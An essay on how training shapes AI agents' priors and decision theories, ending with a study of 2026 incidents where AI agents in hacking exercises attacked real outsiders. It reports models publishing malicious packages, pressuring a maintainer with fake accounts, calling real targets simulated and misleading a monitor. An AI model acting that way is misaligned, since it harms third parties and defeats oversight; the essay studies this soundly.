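A developer may have good reasons to care about the worst case. In *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti and Tamar (2024) judge algorithms by their worst case because they want good results on every task, and they note that the best algorithm by this standard is not, in general, Bayes-optimal for the task distribution. A developer who makes the same choice should not treat the resulting mix of training tasks as a forecast.

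In practice, the mix may not even reflect the worst case accurately. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that teachers use rough substitutes for regret in complex environments, because calculating it exactly requires knowing the best policy. Its own method instead chooses levels by "learnability", favouring those that the student solves only some of the time. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing substitutes for regret miss challenging levels, and proposes a better one. Neither learnability nor regret accounts for how often a level will occur in deployment.

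The mix of tasks also changes during training. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes how the teacher chooses levels according to the student's results, which depend on the levels the student has already practised. The installed prior may therefore partly reflect which levels were hard for one particular network.

### Correcting a biased curriculum

Jiang and colleagues find that a skewed mix of training levels doesn't change the best policy if the agent can determine every relevant fact about a level from its observations and training includes every kind of level that can occur. For example, an agent that can see a whole maze doesn't need to know how common such mazes are. The mix matters when relevant facts stay hidden, such as black ice on a road. A self-driving car trained mostly on icy roads may drive very slowly even in fine weather.

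The simple remedy is to draw the hidden facts at their true rates and let the teacher control everything else, as in the fruit experiment. But ice is rare, so the car would get little practice on it. Jiang and colleagues propose a method called SAMPLR, which lets the teacher choose icy roads but changes what the student learns from them:

1. The student drives part of a road that the teacher has chosen.
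2. The program calculates how likely ice is on each stretch, given the true rate of ice and what the student has experienced so far.
3. It lays out the ice afresh with those probabilities and simulates the student's next move.
4. The student learns from the simulated result instead of the real one.

The teacher thus decides which situations the student practises, but the student still learns the true odds within each one. Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for this training is also optimal under the true odds in every situation the training covers.

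They tested the method on a driving game in which, on average, about 6% of each track was icy. The table gives average scores on Formula 1 tracks the students had not seen.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random levels | Uncorrected curriculum | Curriculum with ice at its true rate | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
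| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR did about as well as the simple remedy at the true rate of ice and clearly better on icier tracks. The uncorrected curriculum came last in every row. Its teacher chose less ice than the others did, probably because dry tracks offer higher scores and so leave more room for regret. The bias was therefore away from ice, not towards the dangerous roads a developer might have expected, and the poor results did not come from making the student too cautious.

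*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), Jiang's doctoral thesis, describes biased data as a drawback that comes with a curriculum's benefits. SAMPLR avoids much of that drawback, but it needs a simulator that can restart from any state, and someone has to supply the "true" rate. In the driving game, the researchers set the rate themselves. On real roads, a developer would have to estimate it from records, and if she used Spanish records for cars sold in Norway, the agent would learn the wrong rate. SAMPLR brings the agent's prior back into line with what the developer believed when she built the agent, and those beliefs may be mistaken.

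### Installing a false belief on purpose

A developer may also want an agent to behave as if it believed something she does not. Standard meta-training produces agents that are indifferent between receiving nothing for certain and an even chance of winning or losing 1. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) describes training agents to seek or avoid such gambles by changing how the training environment responded to the agents. It also describes training agents to treat unfamiliar situations differently, by giving them a measure of how much a group of other models disagreed.

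In Espitia's example of staff bonuses, the firm preferred a manager who trusted his reports too much. In Espitia's other main example, the director of a nuclear plant should choose a manager who trusts his reports too little. Suppose half of all days are dangerous and a warning system is right 90% of the time. The director wants a safety level of 1 on dangerous days and 0.4 on safe ones. The manager agrees about dangerous days but would do nothing on safe ones.

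| Who decides | Level after a warning | Level after no warning | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director, without seeing the warnings | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.090 |
| A manager who trusts the system correctly | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| A manager who thinks it is right 74% of the time | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.072 |

Here a well-calibrated manager is worse than no manager, while one who underrates the warnings is better than either. Both managers set a level that is 0.2 too low on average. The well-calibrated manager's level is only 0.04 too low after a warning but 0.36 too low without one, and squaring the errors gives large ones more weight. The other manager's level is 0.2 too low in both cases. In Espitia's model, a false belief can only spread the bias more evenly, whereas pay can reduce the average bias.

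A developer could give an AI agent the manager's belief by training it in a simulator whose warnings are right 74% of the time. The agent's reward would take the place of the manager's pay, and if the developer could make that reward match her own aims exactly, she wouldn't need the false belief. Espitia's manager never revises his reading of the evidence, but a trained agent with a memory might. If the reliability of the warnings varied between training tasks, and the agent later found out which days had been dangerous, it would learn that the real system is right 90% of the time and go back to doing too little on quiet days. Fixing the reliability at 74% in every training task would prevent this, but the agent would then keep trusting the warnings just as much if the system broke down.

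## Whose evaluation a trained agent inherits when it faces a predictor

Training that rewards an agent's better acts also improves its policy, as long as nobody forecasts what the agent will do. With a forecaster, the act that has the best outcome on each occasion may belong to a policy that has bad outcomes, and a training algorithm can improve the agent's acts while making its policy worse, or the reverse.

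*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. Suppose an experiment randomly assigns a car to drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving may look better. But if a whole fleet drives carefully and other drivers know it, they start cutting the cars off, and journeys take longer than they did on the careful days of the experiment.

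### Rewards that depend on the policy

In the usual model of reinforcement learning, the reward and the next situation depend on the current situation and the agent's act. Bell and colleagues let both also depend on the agent's policy, including the probabilities with which it chooses its acts. They call this model a Newcomblike decision process.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has small payoffs. The transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take only the opaque box, but can't foresee the random draw that settles each choice. She fills the box with probability p. The average rewards are

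one box: 10p
both boxes: 10p + 5
whole policy: V(p) = p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

For any given p, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one. But the best policy is to always take one box, which is worth 10, while always taking both is worth 5.

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the average reward of each act and mostly take the act with the highest estimate. A learner that begins by taking one box 90% of the time finds that one box pays about 9 and both pay about 14, so it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, which lowers both averages but leaves the gap between them at 5. The learner therefore keeps shifting towards taking both boxes, and its income falls with each step, until it almost always takes both and the averages are close to 0 and 5.

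A method that compares whole policies moves p in the opposite direction. It might hold p at 40% for 1,000 rounds, earning about 7 per round, then try 60%, earn about 8, and keep raising p until it reaches 100%. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners settle on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. Comparing policies applies the designer's build-time standard. The value-based learner scores each act with the forecast held fixed, as a causal agent does when it is already facing the boxes.

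### Where value-based learning can end

Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every act it ever chooses has the highest expected reward for an agent following that policy. They prove that a learner can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy if its estimates become accurate and it comes to choose only the acts with the highest estimates. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring too early may instead keep taking one box because it never finds out that taking both would pay more.

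At least one strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy, but that policy may not be good and the learner may not reach it.

| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policies | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes (worth 5) | Take one box (worth 10) |
| Matching a copy's choice, for 2 if both pick A and 1 if both pick B | Always A (2), always B (1), or A a third of the time (0.67) | Always A (2) |
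| Death in Damascus | Choose each city half the time (5) | The same |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a copy, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10 | Play each move a third of the time (−3) | Always play the same move (0) |

In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted the agent's policy and waits in the city the agent is more likely to choose. If the agent is equally likely to choose either city, Death picks one at random. The agent earns 10 if it avoids him, so it would earn 5 on average by tossing a coin. A learner that chooses its favourite city except for occasional experiments can never settle on choosing the two cities with equal probability. It keeps changing its favourite, and as its experiments become rarer, it earns almost nothing.

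Other learners mix their acts more smoothly and reduce the randomness over time. In a variant where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, Bell and colleagues ran such a learner at least 20,000 times for each rate of reduction they tried. It reliably found the best policy if the randomness fell slowly enough. But they also constructed a three-act problem in which learning pushes this kind of learner away from the only ratifiable policy, and proved that it almost surely never settles. In the rock-paper-scissors game, all five simulated runs of each kind of learner kept cycling between moves. Cycling may be better than settling here, since the only policy they could have settled on is the worst one available.

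The result for Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor foresees. If she predicts each act and is right 90% of the time, taking one box averages 9 and taking both averages 6, so a value-based learner takes one. In an earlier experiment, Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2016) found that simple learners chose the act with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Bell and colleagues think a predictor who knows only the probability of each act is more realistic for AI, because someone who has an agent's source code may know how it randomizes without knowing the outcome.

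### Policy gradients and a model trained against its copies

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which Bell and colleagues left for later work. These methods make an act more likely in proportion to how well the episodes containing it scored. Despite the name, they need not follow the true gradient of the policy's value when a predictor is involved. In the small Newcomb problem, with q₁ as the average reward for one box and q₂ as that for both, the true gradient is

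dV/dp = (q₁ − q₂) + [p · dq₁/dp + (1 − p) · dq₂/dp] = −5 + 10 = 5

The usual method estimates only the first term, −5, because it assumes that the policy affects rewards only through the agent's acts. It therefore lowers p when p should rise.

The choice of which rewards to credit to an act can have a similar effect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on the motives that training might select for, explains that basic policy-gradient methods reinforce an act according to its "return", the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. Suppose a predictor who is right 90% of the time pays an agent 10 at the first step if she predicts that it will give up 1 at the second. The return on giving up 1 is −1, so training discourages it. If the developer instead credits the whole episode's reward to every act in it, as is standard for language models, giving up 1 scores 8 on average and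 refusing scores 1. The first method gives an act no credit for earlier rewards, much as a causal designer ignores predictions made before the agent is built.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports a 2026 experiment with Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In most of the training tasks, the model played a Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance of itself. Each got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. For each of 32 prompts, the experimenters sampled 16 answers at a time, graded each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average.

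If the model cooperates 90% of the time, a cooperating answer has an expected payoff of 0.8, a defecting answer has one of 1.8, and the average is 0.9. Training therefore encourages defection, even though a policy of cooperating with probability p is worth p to each copy. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a predictor who knows only p.

After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when asked which decision theory is correct, based on 1,000 samples. On 130 questions about decisions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two changed the other way. Only three of those 24 questions were Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies, while seven involved a predictor, so the change extended beyond the kind of game used in training. But the experimenters designed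 the tasks to produce the effect with few resources. They think it very unlikely that companies train on such direct copies of the dilemma, and they have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

Another approach is to change the learner's model of the world. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses Newcomb's problem to argue that both causal and evidential agents misrepresent the causal structure of their environment.

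### An overseer with a decision theory of her own

So far the reward has been the payoff itself. Often a person or another program has to judge what an agent achieved, and that judge has beliefs too. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies an agent that tries to maximize the score an overseer gives it. The overseer scores each act by how much utility U she expects it to have produced, given the act a and anything else she has observed, o. She can calculate this in two ways:

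evidential score: E[U | a, o]
causal score: E[U | do(a), o]

Here do(a) means that someone sets the act from outside, so the act carries no information about its causes. The agent must also choose between an evidential and a causal expectation when it predicts its score. Two decision theories are therefore involved, and Oesterheld asks which one determines how the agent acts.

Suppose the predictor in the standard Newcomb problem is right 90% of the time. If the overseer counts the agent's money before scoring it, the overseer's decision theory makes no difference, because she has nothing to estimate. A causal agent expects to score $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and an evidential agent expects a higher score from taking only one.

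Now suppose the overseer never sees the money and scores only the act. An evidential overseer scores taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. A causal overseer always scores taking both $1,000 higher than taking one. The agent's act causes the score, so a causal agent and an evidential agent will both choose whichever act the overseer scores higher.

| Agent and overseer | She scores the money she sees | She scores the act alone |
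|---|---|---|
| Causal agent, evidential overseer | Both boxes | One box |
| Evidential agent, causal overseer | One box | Both boxes |

A causal overseer who scores acts alone agrees that an agent that has taken both boxes has probably won little, and that $101,000 is the best estimate of its average winnings. But if she uses such estimates as scores, she will train the agent to take one box. To train it to take both, she has to give scores that she considers inaccurate estimates of its winnings.

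Oesterheld concludes that an overseer who wants her own decision theory to govern the agent must assign the reward before she makes new observations. Rewards assigned this early are less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If she wants to base the reward on both the act and later observations, she needs to make the agent's decision theory match hers. His proofs cover single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, so they don't establish what a learner will do while it is still forming that model.

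An evidential overseer must also decide when to fix her beliefs about the agent. The report on Kimi shows that evidential advice in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy depends on how much the player knows about how often it cooperates. The same calculation applies to an overseer who scores single acts in the small Newcomb problem, where the predictor knows only how often the agent takes one box.

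| What the overseer believes about that rate | Score for one box | Score for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100%, equally likely | 10 | 5 |
| Any rate, equally likely | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Exactly 50% | 5 | 10 |

In the first row, she learns the whole policy from one act. In the last, she already knows the policy, so she learns nothing about the opaque box from the act. If she starts with the beliefs in the first row and keeps the resulting scores throughout training, even a value-based learner will learn to take one box, because its rewards no longer depend on p. If she first tests the agent, finds that it takes one box half the time and scores its acts using that knowledge, she will train it to take both. She can avoid this reversal by scoring the policy, which is worth 5 + 5p whatever she knew beforehand.

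### What training without predictors leaves open

An updating agent and an updateless one usually do equally well in training when no task contains a predictor, so their scores give a developer no reason to prefer either. But if she deploys them where people predict their policies, the updating agent may earn 5 in the small Newcomb problem while the updateless one earns 10.

If the training distribution contains no predictors, the prior it installs gives them no weight, and the training loss doesn't directly constrain what the network does when it faces one. The network's behaviour then depends on how it generalizes, which may reflect its architecture, initial weights or the text it was trained on before reinforcement learning.

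Training with one kind of predictor similarly leaves open which decision procedure an agent has learned. An agent that has learned to take one box from a predictor who foresees individual acts might be following evidential decision theory or an updateless policy, or it might just have a habit of taking opaque boxes. These would lead to different choices in counterfactual mugging. Kimi's training affected its answers to other kinds of problem, but the net shift away from evidential decision theory was only about a third of the answers that had agreed with that theory alone.

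### How language models answer

The 130 questions used to test Kimi come from DTBench, a multiple-choice test of reasoning about predictors and copies. They ask about attitudes and have no correct answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the other 407 questions, which test ability, for example by asking what a particular theory recommends. Oesterheld wrote most of these and Cooper checked them all. According to Epoch AI, which publishes the results, random guessing scores 40% on the ability questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly.

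Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that models with higher ability scores agreed more often with evidential decision theory. Agreement also rose when models used more computation to reason about each question. Anthropic also examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90, the model concluded that the recommendation matched that of evidential decision theory, and it always gave that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that the recommendation matched that of causal decision theory instead, and it gave that answer ten times. So 100 of the 102 answers fit functional decision theory, but only as the model interpreted it.

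In one of those cases, a perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million. The letter arrives only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal, costing $150 million, and the agent will refuse. Paying is good evidence that there is no scandal, so evidential decision theory recommends it. But let s be the chance of a scandal. In millions of dollars, a policy of refusing loses 150s on average, while a policy of paying loses 150s + 100(1 − s). Mythos 5 refused, which fits the build-time standard because refusing is the better policy before the letter arrives. Anthropic notes, however, that the model may have refused partly because it recognized a test.

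Small changes to a problem can show whether a model is calculating or repeating a familiar answer. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports an informal test of seven leading models in early 2026. All seven took one box in the standard problem. The tester then reduced the million dollars to $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box now has an expected value of about $991 and taking both about $1,010, so even an evidential agent should take both. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. Grok calculated roughly the right amounts and still chose one box. Since the tester asked most models only once, and small changes in wording altered their stated confidence, the test is weak evidence of how often each model would give the same answer.

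Cuhel, Za and Panos collected more than 200,000 decisions from seven models in 2026 for *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. This suggests that they responded to the correlation, and that being told they faced a copy of themselves added little. This result is better evidence about an implicit policy than a stated preference for a theory, because the experimenters varied one feature of the situation and observed how choices changed.

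A model may act differently if nobody describes the predictor to it. The wording of a question can also hide an effect of training. In 20 attempts before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma is irrational, and after training it agreed 18 times. But when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, the trained model still never said yes. To learn how an agent treats predictors, a developer would have to estimate its policy from repeated choices, use that estimate to set the payoffs, and test the agent on prompts that don't resemble a known puzzle.

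## Language-model agents that treated real systems as a simulation

In the test-and-deploy model, an agent that mistakes deployment for a test behaves better, because it is trying to pass. In 2026, several language-model agents behaved worse after mistaking real systems for simulated ones. They were doing hacking exercises, where the goal was a successful attack, and they attacked people and companies outside the exercise. Many of them wrote that their targets were simulated, which is the sort of belief a training distribution can produce. But it isn't obvious that this belief explains the attacks.

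### What the agents were told

Each agent was playing "capture the flag", a game in which it had to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. Developers use such exercises to measure hacking ability, and switch off the usual safeguards for them.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents that occurred during exercises built by an outside partner. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. None of the prompts listed the systems the models were allowed to attack.

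| Agent | What it attacked | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public repository of Python software, where it published a malicious package, and then a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| An internal research model | A company whose machine was near its own target on the network | Part of a sealed replica of the internet, until it recognized the company's name and stopped |
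| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company with almost the same name as the fictional target | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A third party's machine | Part of the exercise, but never "simulated" |

Such cases were rare. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the general instructions, which describe a contest and do not say that the internet is simulated. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos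 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs.

### How the agents weighed the evidence

In the incident with the Python package, Mythos 5 saw much evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed the results it had received to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly treated only 1% of them that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question in the other 27%.

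The research model was more careful. After its target shut down, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and some of what it found pointed to a simulation, such as implausibly fast replies. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of this evidence to be signs of a real system, while the model in the original run judged 31% that way.

These comparisons probably overstate the bias. The fresh copies had not read a prompt saying there was no internet access, which would have given them good reason to doubt signs of a connection. Researchers also asked the copies directly whether each result was real, a question Mythos 5 often didn't consider during its run.

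Other results make the model's conduct harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published, that figure had fallen close to zero, although the model had seen more evidence in between that the systems were real. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that no operator would read its answer (27%, compared with 13%).

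Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer in AISI's test was a real person, and catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument in its answers. In 90% of the answers, the model cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant. Real programmers who use such assistants have these files too, so the file should not have changed the probability that the maintainer was real. In 17%, the model argued that a proper exercise would never require an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer could not be an outsider. This assumes the exercise required the attack. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

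### Replays with altered information

Both groups of researchers also cut transcripts at chosen points, changed what the model had been told, and let it continue. Another model supplied the responses, so these replays did not affect any real systems.

| Agent | Information added | Replays in which it went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, before it committed to publishing the package | None | About 45% |
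| Mythos 5, same point | Signs of a real system | About 45% |
| Mythos 5, same incident | A statement that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the planned route |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7, same point | A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7, same point | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7, same point | An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
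| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the exercise | 100% |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | The same 16 and an order not to attack | 12% |

The replays differ in length and in what counts as continuing, so the figures are comparable only within each incident. For Opus 4.7, for example, merely reading the company's pages counts as continuing.

In the second row, the signs of reality raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said that the target might be real from 11% to about 88%, but it acted as before. The AISI replays show a similar gap between what it said and what it did. With more than about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it resumed the task, it attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap in five other models, including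 two of OpenAI's.

One plain statement stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays, but 16 clarifications failed to stop it in AISI's. Timing may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its statement immediately before the model's next step, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary at the start of up to 50 turns. In a separate test, Anthropic reminded the model to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own work followed it.

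### What a strong prior would justify

The figures in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose that 1,000 exercises look alike to an agent, and that 990 are simulated while ten are connected to the real internet by accident. The agent therefore starts with a 99% prior that its setting is simulated. It then sees a sign, such as a valid security certificate, that appears in every real setting and in one simulated setting out of 20. It will see this sign in ten real settings and about 49.5 simulated ones, so the probability that its setting is real is

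10 / (10 + 49.5) ≈ 17%

The sign is twenty times likelier in a real setting, and the agent should still think that it is probably in a simulation. Whether it should attack is a separate matter. Let a successful attack be worth 1 in a simulation, and let it do H units of harm in a real setting. With r as the probability that the setting is real, attacking is worth

(1 − r) · 1 − r · H

and stopping is worth nothing. The agent should stop if H is greater than (1 − r)/r.

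| Signs seen, each independent and 20 times likelier if real | Probability that the setting is real | Harm above which the agent should stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99 |
| One | 17% | 4.95 |
| Two | 80% | 0.25 |
| Three | 98.8% | 0.01 |

If breaking into a stranger's database is more than five times as bad as failing an exercise, the agent should not attack once it has seen one sign that the system is real. If it is more than 99 times as bad, the agent should not attack even before it sees a sign. A designer who compares whole policies when building the agent gets the same answers, because nobody in this case is predicting what the agent will do.

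The signs may not be independent, because a perfect replica of the internet would produce all of them. Suppose the agent's prior is 1% for a real setting, 10% for a perfect replica and 89% for a crude simulation. The signs can rule out the crude simulation, but they can't raise the probability of a real setting above 1/11, or about 9%. An agent with this prior could reasonably remain unconvinced forever, as the research model might have done if it hadn't recognized a company's name. It should still stop if the harm would outweigh the value of ten flags.

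In one follow-up conversation, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. At that probability, an attack is justified only if the harm to a real target would be less than 19 times the value of capturing a flag. When the questioner asked why it was continuing, Mythos 5 called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. It also pointed out that its next step, registering an account, was harmless in itself. But the account was for publishing the malicious package, and a 2% chance that the target was real would justify publishing only if the harm would be less than 49 times the value of a flag. So even if its stated belief was sincere and reasonable, Mythos 5 gave too little weight to the harm it might do.

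### Four explanations of the conduct

The way the models were trained gives some support to a strong prior that a setting is simulated. Anthropic suggests that because many training environments are simulated, its models may lean towards believing they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the ground that the setting was simulated. The setting was simulated in those episodes, so the model's belief was correct in the training where it learned it.

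But a prior towards simulation cannot explain why Mythos 5 became more confident when the evidence should have made it less so. As its attack went on in the AISI replays, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, asked to judge only what the new results showed, found evidence against any connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 replays, and evidence for one in a single replay. Such a prior also doesn't fit Opus 4.7, which knew that it was attacking a real company, or the early Opus 4.6, which never described its setting as simulated.

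The prompts in Anthropic's incidents stated that there was no internet access, so the most charitable explanation is that the agents believed them. Despite this statement, Opus 4.7 noticed that its target was real. The explanation also doesn't account for AISI's incidents, where the general instructions contained no such statement and Mythos 5 still called real people "personas".

The agents may also have pursued the flag regardless of what they believed. The replays in which Mythos 5 changed its statements but not its actions suggest this, as do five passages in the original run where it observed that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated, though none of those steps was harmful. However, a plain statement that the host was real stopped the planned attack, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to publish its package. The research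 model also gave up readily when it could. When Anthropic replayed its run with a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used the command every time, within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

Anthropic and Järviniemi and colleagues both favour biased reasoning as the explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour. It explains why the model's confidence grew and why its invalid arguments all supported carrying on. Most of the evidence for it comes from the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reflect how it reached its decisions. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found faint signs of doubt that the model did not express, but it considers this inconclusive.

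These explanations can be combined. For Mythos 5, training or the prompt could have suggested that it was in a simulation, and biased reasoning could then have preserved that idea because it allowed the task to continue. Opus 4.7's conduct needs a different explanation, because it depended on whether the model thought it had permission, and the model hardly ever considered whether it did.

On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary, and these summaries may have made matters worse. In AISI's test, the summary described the maintainers as personas, so the model began its next stretch of work with that conclusion as a new prior and without most of the evidence behind it. (Järviniemi and colleagues replaced this wording before running their replays, so it can't explain the attacks in those replays.) Summaries don't always entrench an error. In the incident with the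 Python package, Mythos 5 acknowledged real effects in almost no answers before its second summary and in about 40% just after it.

### By whose beliefs to judge them

When Anthropic's testers set up their exercises, they believed the models could not reach the internet. Judged by those beliefs, the conduct looks fine, because every attack was harmless and might win the flag. AISI's testers knew the internet was real, so by their beliefs similar conduct by the same model was seriously wrong. The testers' beliefs at set-up are a poor standard here because Anthropic's testers were mistaken. If they had allowed even a 1% chance of a faulty configuration, then by the earlier calculation they should have wanted an agent that stops.

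Judging the agents by their own beliefs also fails because an agent that is certain enough of a convenient belief, like the one on Marklund and colleagues' grid, always passes. In July Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents and called them closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. One of its automated monitors was similarly misled by Mythos 5's reasoning, flagging about 1% of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning and about half when it saw only the actions and their results.

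A better standard is a reasoner who has the agent's evidence, including the prompt, and weighs it properly. She doesn't need to know about the faulty configuration, because requiring that knowledge would be judging by hindsight. She might well have thought a simulation was possible, or even likely, but she would have stopped because of what was at stake. By this standard, Mythos 5 was at fault in both incidents. Opus 4.7 was also at fault. When asked about its target, it said there was about a 25% chance that the target was a real company unconnected with the exercise. At that probability, an attack is justified only if the harm to a real company would be less than about three times the value of capturing a flag.

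An agent that attacks in a simulation after correctly saying that it is in one is harder to judge. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer two did so only after saying that the setting was simulated. Nobody was hurt, but an agent with this policy is safe only if it rarely mistakes real settings for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model says that it is in a simulation. They cite OpenAI's finding that models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, so models also reason this way in real use.

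### What the developers changed

AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. iTnews reports that AISI is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, and that it scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar conduct. Anthropic introduced monitors that halt a run if a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also set requirements for outside partners and brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include an exercise with no permitted solution. These measures limit the damage regardless of what the agent believes.

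Anthropic also examined how to train a model to stop when it meets a legitimate barrier. Some of its training tasks are ordinary tasks that such a barrier makes impossible, and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a half-trained Mythos 5 with a wider set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, the half-trained model averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version trained on the wider set averaged 2.8.

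This training teaches an agent to respect a barrier, but not to assign a higher probability to an uncertain setting being real. A developer could try to teach that too, by training the agent to act as if every setting were real. This would be a deliberately false belief, like the plant manager's distrust of his warning system, and the calculation suggests that it would often do more good than harm. But it would also undermine the exercises, because an agent that refuses to attack simulated targets can't show how well it hacks. An agent that attacks only the systems named in its task avoids this problem, since it doesn't need to know which systems are real. However, its instructions have to specify those systems, and it has to keep following the instructions over a long run.

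Newer models behave better in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected that somebody was testing their conduct far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or better at recognizing the test.
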